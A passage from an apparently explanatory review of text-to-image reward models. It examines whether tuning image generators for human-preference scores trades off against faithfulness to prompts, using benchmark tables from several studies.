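An experiment on HPSv2 gives another hint. Wu and colleagues tried freezing parts of CLIP during training, so that the votes could change only the rest. With the text half frozen, accuracy fell only from 83.3% to 82.9%, but with the image half frozen it fell to 78.4%. Most of what the network learned from the votes seems to concern images and not the meaning of prompts. (Retraining the image half can also improve how it matches a text, so the two can't be separated completely.)

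Prompt match does affect people's overall preferences. Xu and colleagues found that a blend of CLIP similarity and an aesthetic score predicted their annotators' choices better than either alone. ImageReward, which they trained directly on those choices, was even more accurate.

A single reward also averages over people who want different things. If half the voters care only about the number of cups and half only about looks, the plain image and the beautiful one get equal votes, so the reward gives them equal scores even though no voter likes them equally. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, so researchers can fit a separate reward for each person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for the 631 users with the most recorded pairs, and tests each reward on 50 choices it was not fitted to. HPSv2's dataset doesn't record who made each choice, so nobody can recover individual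 weights from it.

### Can preference rewards tell who is happy and who is angry?

Lin and colleagues tested three preference rewards on Winoground, the caption-matching benchmark described earlier. In one item, the two captions differ only in who is happy and who is angry, the person on the phone or the other person. They also compared the rewards with people's judgments of how well generated images matched their prompts in two sets, DrawBench and COCO-T2I. For these two sets, the table gives the AUROC, on which random guessing scores 50.

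| Score | Winoground: text | image | group | DrawBench | COCO-T2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 50 | 50 |
| CLIPScore | 27.8 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 49.1 | 63.7 |
| HPSv2 | 11.5 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 63.1 | 60.3 |
| PickScore | 23.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 72.3 | 61.5 |
| ImageReward | 42.8 | 15.3 | 12.8 | 70.4 | 77.0 |
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 | – | – |

All three rewards have group scores below chance, while people score 85.5. But the group score partly tests something the rewards never learned. It requires the right caption to score higher than the wrong one for each image, which means comparing scores across prompts. Votes between images for one prompt don't determine how scores compare across prompts. A reward could rank the images for every prompt perfectly and still get a group score of zero if it added 5 to every score for one caption in each pair.

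The image score is a fairer test because it compares two images for the same caption, which is what the rewards were trained to do. The rewards fall below chance on this test too. An item counts only if the right image scores higher under both captions, so a reward that favors the same image whatever the caption always fails. HPSv2 passed 7.8% of items. Even if it was right only half the time when its choice depended on the caption, it must have favored the same image under both captions on about 84% of items, as would be expected of a score that responded mostly to looks.

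However, preference training may not be the cause. CLIPScore has an image score of 11.5 without any training on votes, so PickScore and HPSv2 may have kept CLIP's weakness at binding. The rewards do better on EqBen, the other caption-matching benchmark, where their group scores range from 17.1 to 26.4, all above chance. On DrawBench and COCO-T2I, they agree with people about prompt match more often than chance, though less often than VQAScore does. The rewards probably detect a missing cup much more reliably than a mix-up over who is angry. They may also succeed partly because better generators tend to make images that are both more attractive and more faithful.

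These results cover reward models from 2023 built on CLIP and BLIP. HPSv3 has a stronger network and might do better on Winoground, but even a stronger network can't infer a preference for faithfulness that doesn't show in its training votes.

### Public votes and faithfulness

Arena-T2I Hard is Ban and colleagues' set of 310 difficult prompts from a public arena (June 2026). It allows a comparison of preference and faithfulness for leading systems. The faithfulness score is the share of a prompt's questions, about 30 on average, that the image passes. The arena calculates its own scores from votes using the Bradley-Terry model. The last column gives each system's faithfulness on the much easier prompts of Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG).

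| System | Faithfulness, Arena-T2I Hard | Rank in public votes | Public score | Faithfulness, DSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.855 | 3 | 1244 | 0.946 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 8 | 1170 | 0.934 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.796 | 4 | 1242 | 0.942 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 29 | 1109 | 0.914 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 21 | 1132 | 0.917 |
| Nano Banana | 0.768 | 14 | 1152 | 0.921 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.722 | 27 | 1115 | 0.938 |
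| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 17 | 1148 | 0.928 |
| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 22 | 1130 | 0.913 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 | 0.609 | 15 | 1151 | 0.837 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 42 | 1049 | 0.855 |

Recraft V4 has the fourth-best faithfulness but ranks only 29th in the public votes. Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranks higher in the votes, at 15th, but is tenth of these eleven in faithfulness. Ban and colleagues call the public ranking a "weak proxy" for faithfulness, and make the stronger claim in their abstract that high rankings "fail to predict faithfulness".

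The table supports the milder phrase better than the stronger one. The two rankings have a moderate Spearman correlation of about 0.65, and the public ranking correctly predicts the more faithful system in 40 of the 54 pairs whose faithfulness scores differ. The three most faithful of the eleven systems are also the three most popular, and Ideogram 3 is last in both rankings. Among the seven systems in between, however, the correlation is negative, between −0.3 and −0.4. The public ranking can separate strong systems from weak ones, but it is of little use for choosing among those in the middle.

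With only eleven systems, none of these figures is precise. A rough 95% interval for the overall correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and leaving out Recraft V4 raises the estimate to nearly 0.8. As noted earlier, GenOlympiad found a strong correlation between public rankings and its own test of hard prompts.

Ranks can also make small differences look large. Arena scores usually follow a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. If that holds here, Hunyuan Image 3.0, which leads Recraft V4 by 42 points, would win about 56% of votes between them. That is close to the 54% in the example above, where voters cared about faithfulness but a small advantage in appeal outweighed one mistake.

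The two rankings also use different prompts. Ban and colleagues chose theirs for length and number of questions. Their prompts average 2,522 characters, while a random sample of the arena's prompts averaged 617. A system that handles very long prompts well gains little from this in the public votes. This may explain part of Recraft V4's result, since it comes eighth of the eleven on DSG's shorter prompts. Recraft V4's faithfulness also varies by subject. On Arena-T2I Hard it leads all the systems on portraits, with 0.881, but scores 0.720 on prompts for 3D modelling. Prompt length can't explain the whole mismatch, because on DSG the correlation with public rank is still only about 0.62, and Hunyuan Image 3.0 comes last.

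### Overlooked errors or forgiven ones

Ban and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that people sometimps put aesthetics ahead of matching the prompt exactly. That could happen for two reasons, and each calls for a different response from developers.

Voters may overlook errors. One of the benchmark's prompts describes a young woman with two pupils in each eye, a particular tattoo, a lip ring and dozens of other details. The prompt yields 74 questions, and Nano Banana Pro's image failed about 17 of them. Few people would check that many details before voting. If voters miss errors, their votes understate how much users care about faithfulness, and so does a reward trained on those votes.

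Or voters may notice the errors and reasonably not mind. Someone who wants a striking portrait may not care that the lip ring is missing. The votes would then fairly record what people want, and the faithfulness score would be at fault because it can deduct as much for a missing lip ring as for hair of the wrong colour.

The vote totals fit both explanations, and each is probably true of some voters. An experiment could test this by showing some voters a list of each image's errors before they choose. If voters had been overlooking errors, the more faithful images should gain votes, and if they didn't mind the errors, the votes should stay about the same. But a list might also make people care about details they would otherwise ignore. To check for that, researchers could let voters choose first, then ask them which details were wrong, and look separately at the choices of those who had noticed.

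Another test would vary how visible an error is and how much it matters. One wrong digit in a poster's phone number is easy to miss but ruins the poster, while a wall in the wrong shade of green is easy to see but may not matter. Voters who overlook errors would penalize the wrong shade more than the wrong digit, and voters who forgive small errors would do the reverse.

ImageReward's annotators had to rate how well each image matched its prompt before they ranked the images, so they had at least looked for errors. When they still ranked a less faithful image higher, they are less likely to have simply missed its errors. But their instructions told them to put quality first in most cases, so the rankings can't show what they would have chosen for themselves.

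What users do after they vote would be better evidence. A teacher might choose the beautiful picture with one cup missing, then find it useless when making the worksheet and go back for another. If people often return for a more faithful image, their first choice was an oversight. If they keep and use the picture, the missing detail probably didn't matter to them.

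## Experiments that tuned a model on one criterion alone

Three teams have tested what happens to an image generator when it is trained for one criterion. They tuned each base model separately on several rewards and measured how the other scores changed. Lee and colleagues used Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) used Janus-Pro in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, and Ban and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev.

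In all three experiments, training for looks sometimes made images less faithful to the prompt. The loss varied widely, and for one model, whether faithfulness fell or rose depended on who scored the images.

Only Lee and colleagues trained on a pure appeal score, VILA, which ignores the prompt. The other two teams used preference rewards, whose scores depend on the prompt. If training on a preference reward makes images less faithful, the drop is partly due to the reward's failure to enforce faithfulness, not only to a conflict between faithfulness and appeal.

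### Tuning on the best and worst of sixteen images

Lee and colleagues generated 16 images with each base model for each of 100,000 prompts. They scored the images with one reward, then tuned each model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), using the highest-scoring image for each prompt as the preferred image and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected image. They did this separately with VILA for appeal, VQAScore for faithfulness, and MPS, a preference reward built on CLIP.

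The researchers tested a tuned model by comparing its images with the base model's for the same prompts and counting how often the tuned model scored higher on each measure. An unchanged model would score higher 50% of the time.

| Base model | Tuned on | Wins on MPS (%) | Wins on VQAScore (%) | Wins on VILA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | MPS | 58.5 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| SDXL | VQAScore | 53.1 | 50.6 | 55.9 |
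| SDXL | VILA | 52.6 | 46.4 | 81.8 |
| SD3 Medium | MPS | 55.2 | 53.2 | 54.4 |
| SD3 Medium | VQAScore | 52.1 | 53.2 | 52.9 |
| SD3 Medium | VILA | 53.1 | 48.7 | 70.1 |

Tuning SDXL on VILA gave a very large gain on VILA and a loss on VQAScore that is probably not due to chance. The SDXL test used about 1,600 Parti prompts, and with that many, chance alone would usually keep a win rate within 2.5 points of 50%. The 49.3% after tuning on MPS is well within that margin. The 48.7% for SD3 Medium is also well within its margin, which is about 3 points because the test set, DPG-Bench, has 1,065 prompts.

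How much faithfulness SDXL lost is harder to say. A win rate counts a drop from 0.91 to 0.90 the same as a drop from 0.91 to 0.20. The 46.4% could therefore mean that many images got very slightly worse, or that a few prompts went badly wrong while most stayed the same. Lee and colleagues do show one error that anybody would notice. The prompt asks for a cat sitting on a box with a drawing of an elephant on it. After tuning on VILA, the whole picture became a drawing, cat included. (That example comes from a model tuned with their own method, not with DPO.)

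Tuning on VQAScore didn't lower appeal. On SDXL it raised VILA more than it raised VQAScore, which barely moved. This is weak evidence that a model can become more faithful without losing appeal, because faithfulness hardly improved. One possible reason for the small gain in VQAScore is that images from the same model often share mistakes, as with the pairs shown to voters. The best and worst of 16 images on VQAScore may then differ mainly in how clearly they show the objects, which would also explain the rise in VILA.

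The decline from tuning on VILA also depended on the training method. Lee and colleagues tried two alternatives to DPO on the same task. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that aims for a fixed gap between the two images, and their own method, CaPO, first converts the rewards into expected win rates.

| Method, tuning SDXL on VILA | Wins on VILA (%) | Wins on VQAScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
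| DPO | 81.8 | 46.4 |
| IPO | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| CaPO | 83.1 | 49.6 |

CaPO increased appeal slightly more than DPO did, with almost no loss of faithfulness. If the gain in appeal had caused DPO's drop in faithfulness, CaPO should have shown a similar drop. Most of DPO's drop therefore seems to come from how DPO trains the model.

Another comparison is between tuning on human votes and tuning on the choices of PickScore, a reward model trained on such votes. Diffusion-DPO, the original DPO method for diffusion models, tuned SDXL on people's choices from Pick-a-Pic. Lee and colleagues also ran DPO on images that SDXL generated from Pick-a-Pic prompts, using PickScore to choose the best and worst. The VILA aesthetic score rose from 5.95 to 6.05 with the human choices and to 6.07 with PickScore's. But average VQAScore, which measures faithfulness, rose from 0.826 to 0.834 with the human choices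 and was 0.825 with PickScore's. Perhaps people's votes contain information about faithfulness that PickScore did not learn. The difference may also have come from the images, since people chose among images from several generators and PickScore only among SDXL's.

The study has two main weaknesses. First, the scores are all automatic. Lee and colleagues' user study covered only models tuned on several rewards together, so it did not test whether people would notice the loss from tuning on VILA alone. Second, they saved each model every 1,000 steps and kept the version with the highest win rate on its training reward. This favours versions heavily optimised for that reward, whatever happens to the other scores. A developer who also tracked VQAScore might have stopped earlier and lost less.

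The results for SD3 Medium also suggest that runs differ for reasons unrelated to the reward. With IPO, the model tuned on MPS had a 51.1% win rate on MPS, lower than the 58.3% for the model tuned on VILA. Tuning on a score should raise it at least as much as tuning on a different one, so differences of a few points between single runs deserve little weight.

### Saturated colours and simple scenes

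Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, instead of removing noise. Hong and colleagues tuned two sizes of it, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, for about 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They trained separate copies on three rewards:

- HPSv2, the preference reward whose annotators had instructions to put appeal first.
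- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the objects a text names.
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 and LAION aesthetic predictor scores but lowered those from Grounding DINO and ORM. Training on either faithfulness reward instead raised that reward steadily and lowered HPSv2, the LAION score and DeQA-Score, which measures technical quality. The curves for the 7-billion-parameter model look much the same.

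This is the clearest two-way trade-off in the three studies, but its size is uncertain because Hong and colleagues plot these changes without tabulating them. VQAScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards, even the two for faithfulness. So either the images matched their prompts better in ways that VQAScore did not measure, or the model was learning to score well on ORM and the detector in particular.

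The images changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid backgrounds and unrealistically saturated colours, and objects were more often malformed or in the wrong place. Training on the detector or ORM produced simpler scenes, with the named objects in the middle and less variety between images. A detector can find a handbag more easily against a blank wall than in a crowded shop, so plain scenes would plausibly raise its scores.

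HPSv2 training also broke down shortly after 1,200 steps, when the scores began to collapse, so the curves for that reward stop there.

### Defects that the rewards missed

Some faults appeared whichever reward Hong and colleagues used. Tennis rackets were bent in impossible ways, people had duplicate limbs, and in one image a human body merged with the head of a bear. These faults made the images less appealing and arguably less faithful too, since someone who asks for a bear and a person isn't asking for a mixture of the two.

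To find out why training didn't remove these defects, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images made from the same prompt. People had judged one image in each pair free of such defects and the other flawed. A useful reward should score the clean image higher.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| DeQA-Score | 104 | 0 | 98 |
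| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPSv2 and DeQA-Score did about as well as chance at scoring clean images above flawed ones. The LAION predictor did worse than chance by a statistically significant margin, so training on it would tend to encourage defects. Scores can strongly favor the flawed image. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290, and ORM gave them 0.60 and 1.0.

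The faithfulness rewards mostly failed to distinguish between the images instead. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of the pairs, and when they did prefer one, it was the clean one about three times out of four. A detector that recognises a racket may give it the full score however bent it is, and the resulting tie gives the generator no training signal to straighten it.

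Hong and colleagues then built a reward for this problem, ArtifactReward. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open multimodal model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and uses the probabilities of the two answers:

ArtifactReward = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

An automatic procedure improved the question given to the model, without training the model itself. It started from a simple version, used labelled images that the model had got wrong to write new versions, and kept those that best separated clean images from flawed ones. One resulting question includes instructions to look for odd lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The procedure needed only about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward's accuracy on the pairs was 80%, counting ties as half correct. But the paper doesn't describe a test set separate from the images used to improve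 the question, so that figure may be too high.

Adding ArtifactReward to the training made images much more realistic. On EvalAlign, a benchmark that includes a score for image plausibility, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.764 before tuning, 0.757 after training on HPSv2 alone, and 0.930 after training on HPSv2 with ArtifactReward added.

### The same models on WISE

The trade-off in the training curves largely disappears when another judge scores the 1-billion model. WISE is a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o rates each image for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The overall score combines them as

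WiScore = 0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × appeal

A benchmark for decorative images might reasonably reverse these weights. The last column of the table shows the reversed weights, with appeal at 0.7, consistency at 0.1 and realism still at 0.2.

| Janus-Pro | Tuned on | Consistency | Realism | Appeal | WiScore | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | nothing | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 | 0.361 |
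| 1B | HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 | 0.548 |
| 1B | Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 | 0.329 | 0.419 |
| 1B | ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 | 0.370 | 0.481 |
| 7B | nothing | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.468 | 0.540 |
| 7B | HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 | 0.594 |
| 7B | Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.469 | 0.528 |
| 7B | ORM | 0.442 | 0.580 | 0.598 | 0.485 | 0.578 |

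In the 1-billion model, every reward raised all three ratings, and HPSv2 training improved consistency slightly more than training with the object detector did. The smaller model started out weak, far inside the Pareto frontier, so almost any sensible training may have helped it. The prompts may also explain the difference from the training curves, since choosing the right festival food is a different task from putting a handbag beside a toaster.

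In the 7-billion model, HPSv2 training raised appeal but lowered consistency and realism. Training with the detector improved consistency a little but lowered appeal and realism somewhat. Only ORM training improved all three. Hong and colleagues write that the 7-billion results mirror those of the smaller model, which is fair for the benefits of ArtifactReward but not for the effects of the single rewards.

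A second benchmark, LMM4LMM, gave similar results. It uses two fine-tuned judges, one for how good an image looks and one for how well it matches the prompt. In the 1-billion-parameter model, all three rewards raised both scores, although HPSv2 raised the match score only from 0.506 to 0.507. In the 7-billion-parameter model, HPSv2 lowered the match score from 0.542 to 0.521 and the score for looks from 0.439 to 0.436, while ORM and the detector again raised both.

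Which reward appears best depends on the weights. Under WISE's own weights, ORM training beats HPSv2 training at both model sizes, and at 7 billion parameters HPSv2 training is worse than no tuning. With the weights reversed, HPSv2 training comes first at both sizes. HPSv2 also overtakes ORM without a complete reversal. If realism keeps its weight of 0.2, this happens once the weight on appeal reaches about 0.19 for the smaller model and about 0.51 for the larger one.

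Adding ArtifactReward to HPSv2 in the 1-billion-parameter model raised realism from 0.452 to 0.576 but cut appeal from 0.612 to 0.547, perhaps because ArtifactReward removed saturated colours that GPT-4o had scored highly. WiScore therefore rose from 0.359 to 0.380, but with its weights reversed, the score fell from 0.548 to 0.528. Most people would probably still prefer the images with fewer extra limbs, but the rise in WiScore can't establish that because it depends on the weights.

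### HPSv3 and the checklist reward

Ban and colleagues used longer and more realistic prompts. They randomly sampled 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing from prompts that users had typed into a public arena. Their faithfulness reward came from Qwen3.5-27B's answers to about 18 questions per prompt, some of which depended on others. They trained with GRPO, generating 24 images per prompt.

Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps on HPSv3 alone raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its faithfulness by about 14%. Training on faithfulness alone raised faithfulness by 8% and didn't raise PickScore or HPSv3.

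These percentages are not directly comparable. Faithfulness is a share of questions, so it has a real zero, and a 14% loss would take a model from 0.70 to about 0.60. The zero point of HPSv3, like that of any Bradley-Terry score, is arbitrary, so the percentage change depends on where the scale starts. A rise from 9 to 12 is 33%, but if the scale started five points higher, the same improvement would run from 14 to 17, or 21%.

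The effects on FLUX.1-dev were smaller. After 1,250 steps, PickScore training had lowered faithfulness by 1.1%, while faithfulness training had raised faithfulness by 6.8% and lowered PickScore by 2.5%. The 2.5% drop may matter more than it seems. The tuned SDXL models in the study by Lee and colleagues averaged PickScores near 22.7. If FLUX.1-dev started around there, it lost about 0.57 points, and by the Bradley-Terry formula an image scoring 0.57 points lower than another would win only about 36% of votes.

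Ban and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 to limit drift in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and no penalty for FLUX.1-dev, yet FLUX.1-dev changed less. The penalty therefore doesn't explain the difference, and the two models differ in too many other ways to identify the cause.

To check the results outside the training set-up, Ban and colleagues scored the tuned models on Arena-T2I Hard and DPG-Bench, with Gemini 3 Flash answering the questions in place of Qwen. They also had Gemini compare images from the tuned and base models on the 1,000 test prompts, with instructions to judge prompt match, the quality of any text in the image, and overall visual quality.

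| Base model | Tuned on | Faithfulness, Arena-T2I Hard | Faithfulness, DPG-Bench | Wins against base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium | nothing | 0.328 | 0.894 | – |
| SD3.5 Medium | PickScore | 0.353 | 0.894 | 52.2 |
| SD3.5 Medium | ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.894 | 32.8 |
| SD3.5 Medium | HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.875 | 32.9 |
| FLUX.1-dev | nothing | 0.446 | 0.902 | – |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore | 0.463 | 0.919 | 60.8 |
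| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 0.468 | 0.909 | 50.7 |

Tuning on HPSv3 also harmed Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Faithfulness on Arena-T2I Hard fell from 0.328 to 0.281, also about 14%, and the tuned model lost two out of three comparisons with the model it started from. On FLUX.1-dev, however, the same reward raised faithfulness on both sets of prompts and barely changed overall quality.

FLUX.1-dev's small loss of faithfulness from PickScore training also becomes a small gain here. The judge and prompts were different, and the final FLUX.1-dev models had trained for longer than the 1,250 steps above. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. Even with the same judge, whether faithfulness rises or falls can depend on the prompts. ImageReward training lowered FLUX.1-dev's faithfulness to 0.425 on Arena-T2I Hard but raised it to 0.910 on DPG-Bench.

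After tuning with ImageReward, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium matched prompts as well as before but won only 32.8% of comparisons, so training must have damaged something that the faithfulness questions don't cover. This result wasn't a trade-off between faithfulness and appeal.

Human votes point the same way. People didn't compare these models with the base model directly. They compared each of them, and the base model, with another version that Ban and colleagues had tuned on a combined reward. That version won 425 of 760 votes against the base model, 154 of 274 against the PickScore model, 119 of 189 against the HPSv3 model, and 213 of 223 against the ImageReward model. The Bradley-Terry formula can turn these into estimates of how each tuned model would do against the base:

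| SD3.5 Medium tuned on | Estimated human votes against base (%) | Rough 95% interval | Gemini's comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 50 | 43 to 57 | 52.2 |
| HPSv3 | 43 | 35 to 51 | 32.9 |
| ImageReward | 6 | 3 to 10 | 32.8 |

People seem to have judged the ImageReward model far more harshly than Gemini did. Ban and colleagues suggest its images contain visible artifacts, which people penalise more heavily than Gemini does. The HPSv3 model probably did worse with people too, but by less than Gemini's judgments suggest, and the interval barely includes zero loss.

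Ban and colleagues did not include the model tuned only on faithfulness in the human votes, Gemini's comparisons or the two extra benchmarks. Its 8% gain is therefore based on answers from Qwen, which also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from learning Qwen's mistakes. There is also no direct evidence of whether people would prefer that model to the original.

### Which losses hold up

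The fall in faithfulness after tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 is the largest clearly measured loss. It appeared with two judges and on three sets of prompts. Ban and colleagues also generated new images with two more random seeds, and the models' average win rates against one another hardly changed. But this checks only for random variation in generating images, and a second training run might have come out differently. The result for FLUX.1-dev also shows that HPSv3 training doesn't always reduce faithfulness.

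The loss from training the larger Janus-Pro on HPSv2 is smaller, at about 4% on both WISE and LMM4LMM. This result is fairly convincing because the two benchmarks use different judges and prompts. SDXL's loss after DPO on VILA is probably real too, but it may be tiny, and it nearly disappeared with a different training method.

Several other losses are too small to count as evidence of a conflict. These include the drops in VQAScore after tuning SDXL on MPS and SD3 Medium on VILA, and the 1.1% drop in FLUX.1-dev's faithfulness.

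The choice of scorer matters most for the smaller Janus-Pro. After HPSv2 training, faithfulness fell according to the detector and ORM but rose according to GPT-4o's scores on WISE. After training for faithfulness, appeal fell according to HPSv2 and the LAION predictor but rose according to GPT-4o. The LAION predictor scored the flawed image higher in most of the 202 pairs, so a fall in its score doesn't necessarily mean a fall in appeal. GPT-4o may have biases too, including one towards bright colours.

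Training for faithfulness seems to have reduced appeal less than training for looks reduced faithfulness. It lowered PickScore slightly on FLUX.1-dev, didn't lower VILA on either of the models that Lee and colleagues used, and lowered Janus-Pro's appeal according to only some scorers. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) gives some indirect support. It added training on visual reasoning to a preference reward, and generators tuned on that reward kept high scores for appeal. The differences between rewards were smaller than the gap between neighbouring quality tiers in LAION's data, though that is a loose standard.

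However, the faithfulness rewards also achieved less. VQAScore tuning had a win rate of 50.6% on its own measure, compared with 81.8% for VILA tuning, and a model that has hardly changed can't have lost much. A fair comparison would tune one copy of a model for faithfulness and another for appeal until both had moved equally far from the original, as measured by KL divergence for example, and then compare how much each had lost on the other criterion. None of the three studies did this.

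These experiments also can't always distinguish a conflict between the criteria from a general decline in image quality. If HPSv3 training had made images more beautiful and less faithful, people who cared mostly about looks should have preferred them, but there is no sign of that in the votes. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) similarly reports that images got visibly worse as the rewards used in training kept rising. In such cases, training raised the model's score but made its images less faithful, and may not have made them more appealing.

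## Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

The losses in these experiments might mean that developers always have to choose between faithfulness and appeal. The argument for that conclusion runs:

1. Faithfulness and appeal favour different images.
2. The model is already on the Pareto frontier.
3. Therefore any gain on one standard costs something on the other.

The argument that the trade-off is unavoidable assumes, first, that the two standards favor different images and, second, that models are already on the frontier, where a gain on one standard requires a loss on the other. The conclusion follows almost directly from the second premise. The first premise is the reason to expect a frontier with more than one point, because if the same images were best by both standards, a single model could lead on both. The first premise holds for some prompts, but the second seems to be false for several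 models that researchers have tuned.

### Whether the standards favour different images

Prompts that request unattractive images, such as the dim street in faded colours, give the clearest support for the first premise. An image that follows such a prompt more faithfully is usually less appealing.

An ordinary prompt doesn't necessarily force a trade-off just because the two standards favour different images. A score that ignores the prompt may rate a mountain sunset above every possible picture of cups, but a picture of two cups need not look worse than a picture of one, since the same morning light could fall on both. Tuning involves a trade-off only if correcting a model's errors makes its images less attractive. This is more likely when a prompt leaves little freedom, for instance by asking for dozens of objects that fill the frame.

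Prompts that conflict with aesthetic appeal would also have to be common to lower average appeal by much. If one prompt in fifty calls for an unattractive image, and following it lowers appeal by 2 points on a 10-point scale, average appeal falls by only 0.04 points. Much of the research on tuning uses GenEval's prompts, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear", which don't call for anything ugly.

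### Whether the model is on the frontier

The second premise depends on which models count as available. For a developer deciding how to tune a model, these are the models that tuning could produce from it. There is little reason to expect a freshly trained model to be on the frontier of that set, since ordinary training optimizes for neither faithfulness nor aesthetic appeal.

One tuned version that improves on both standards is enough to refute the premise that the trade-off is unavoidable for a given model. Confirming the premise is much harder, because failing to find such a version doesn't show that none exists. A model that has already been tuned heavily for both standards could be close to the point where improving one means worsening the other. The premise might therefore be true of some leading commercial models even if it is false of the open models in these experiments. Outside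 researchers mostly can't tune the commercial models to find out.

### Three causes of loss

When tuning for one standard lowers the other, there are at least three possible causes:

- The prompt contains a real conflict. No image can satisfy it fully and also look as good as a less faithful one, so every training method will face the same loss.
- The reward ignores the other standard. A counting reward gives the same score to a sharp picture of two cups and a blurred one, so training can lose sharpness without losing any reward. A better reward would prevent this.
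- The model drifts away from the original. Training changes things that the reward never required it to change, such as lighting or anatomy, and damages abilities that the original model had. Keeping the tuned model closer to the original would prevent this, even with the same reward.

Gaps in the reward and drift from the original model often act together, since a reward that ignores lighting also does nothing to stop the lighting from drifting. An experiment can separate drift from real conflict by using the same prompts and reward but varying how closely training holds the model to the original. If the model becomes just as faithful with less loss of appeal, the extra loss was not necessary for faithfulness. Liu and colleagues ran this experiment in *Flow-GRPO*.

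### Flow-GRPO with and without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GenEval's automatic checks as the reward. The reward follows fixed rules, none of which concern lighting, sharpness or style. For a counting prompt, an image with three giraffes instead of four gets 0.75, by the formula in the first section. For a prompt about position or colour, an image gets part of the reward for the right number of objects, and the rest if the position or colour is also right.

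The training prompts came from GenEval's own templates, without any that appear in the test. (Liu and colleagues also removed prompts that differed from a test prompt only in the order of the objects.) They included more prompts of the kinds that the model found hard, with seven on position and five on counting for every one on a single object's colour. Overall accuracy rose from 63% to 95%:

| GenEval task | Before tuning (%) | After tuning (%) |
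|---|---|---|
| Single object | 98 | 100 |
| Two objects | 78 | 99 |
| Counting | 50 | 95 |
| Colours | 81 | 92 |
| Position | 24 | 99 |
| Attribute binding | 52 | 86 |

Liu and colleagues also tuned separate copies of the model to write requested text on signs and to score well on PickScore. The text reward is 1 minus the number of single-character corrections needed divided by the length of the requested text, with a minimum of 0. They trained one version of each copy with the KL penalty and one without it. To look for side effects, they generated images for DrawBench, a varied set of prompts, and scored them on five automatic measures. Two of these, the LAION predictor and DeQA-Score, ignore the prompt, and the other three are preference rewards.

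| Tuned on | KL penalty | Score on the task | LAION | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | no | 95% | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | yes | 95% | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text | no | 93% | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
| Text | yes | 92% | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
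| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

Without the penalty, GenEval training made the images much worse. DeQA-Score, the measure of technical quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. PickScore fell by 1.18, and by the Bradley-Terry formula, an image scoring 1.18 lower than another would win only about 24% of votes. Someone who saw only this version might conclude that accurate counting lowers image quality.

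But the version with the penalty is just as accurate, so most of that damage was avoidable. The penalty prevented about 95% of the loss on DeQA-Score and 70% of the loss on the LAION predictor. The remaining drop of 0.14 on the LAION predictor could reflect a small real conflict, or drift that the penalty failed to prevent. All three preference rewards rose, but they also depend on the prompt, so part of their rise may come from better faithfulness. The table therefore shows a very large gain in faithfulness with a very small loss of appeal.

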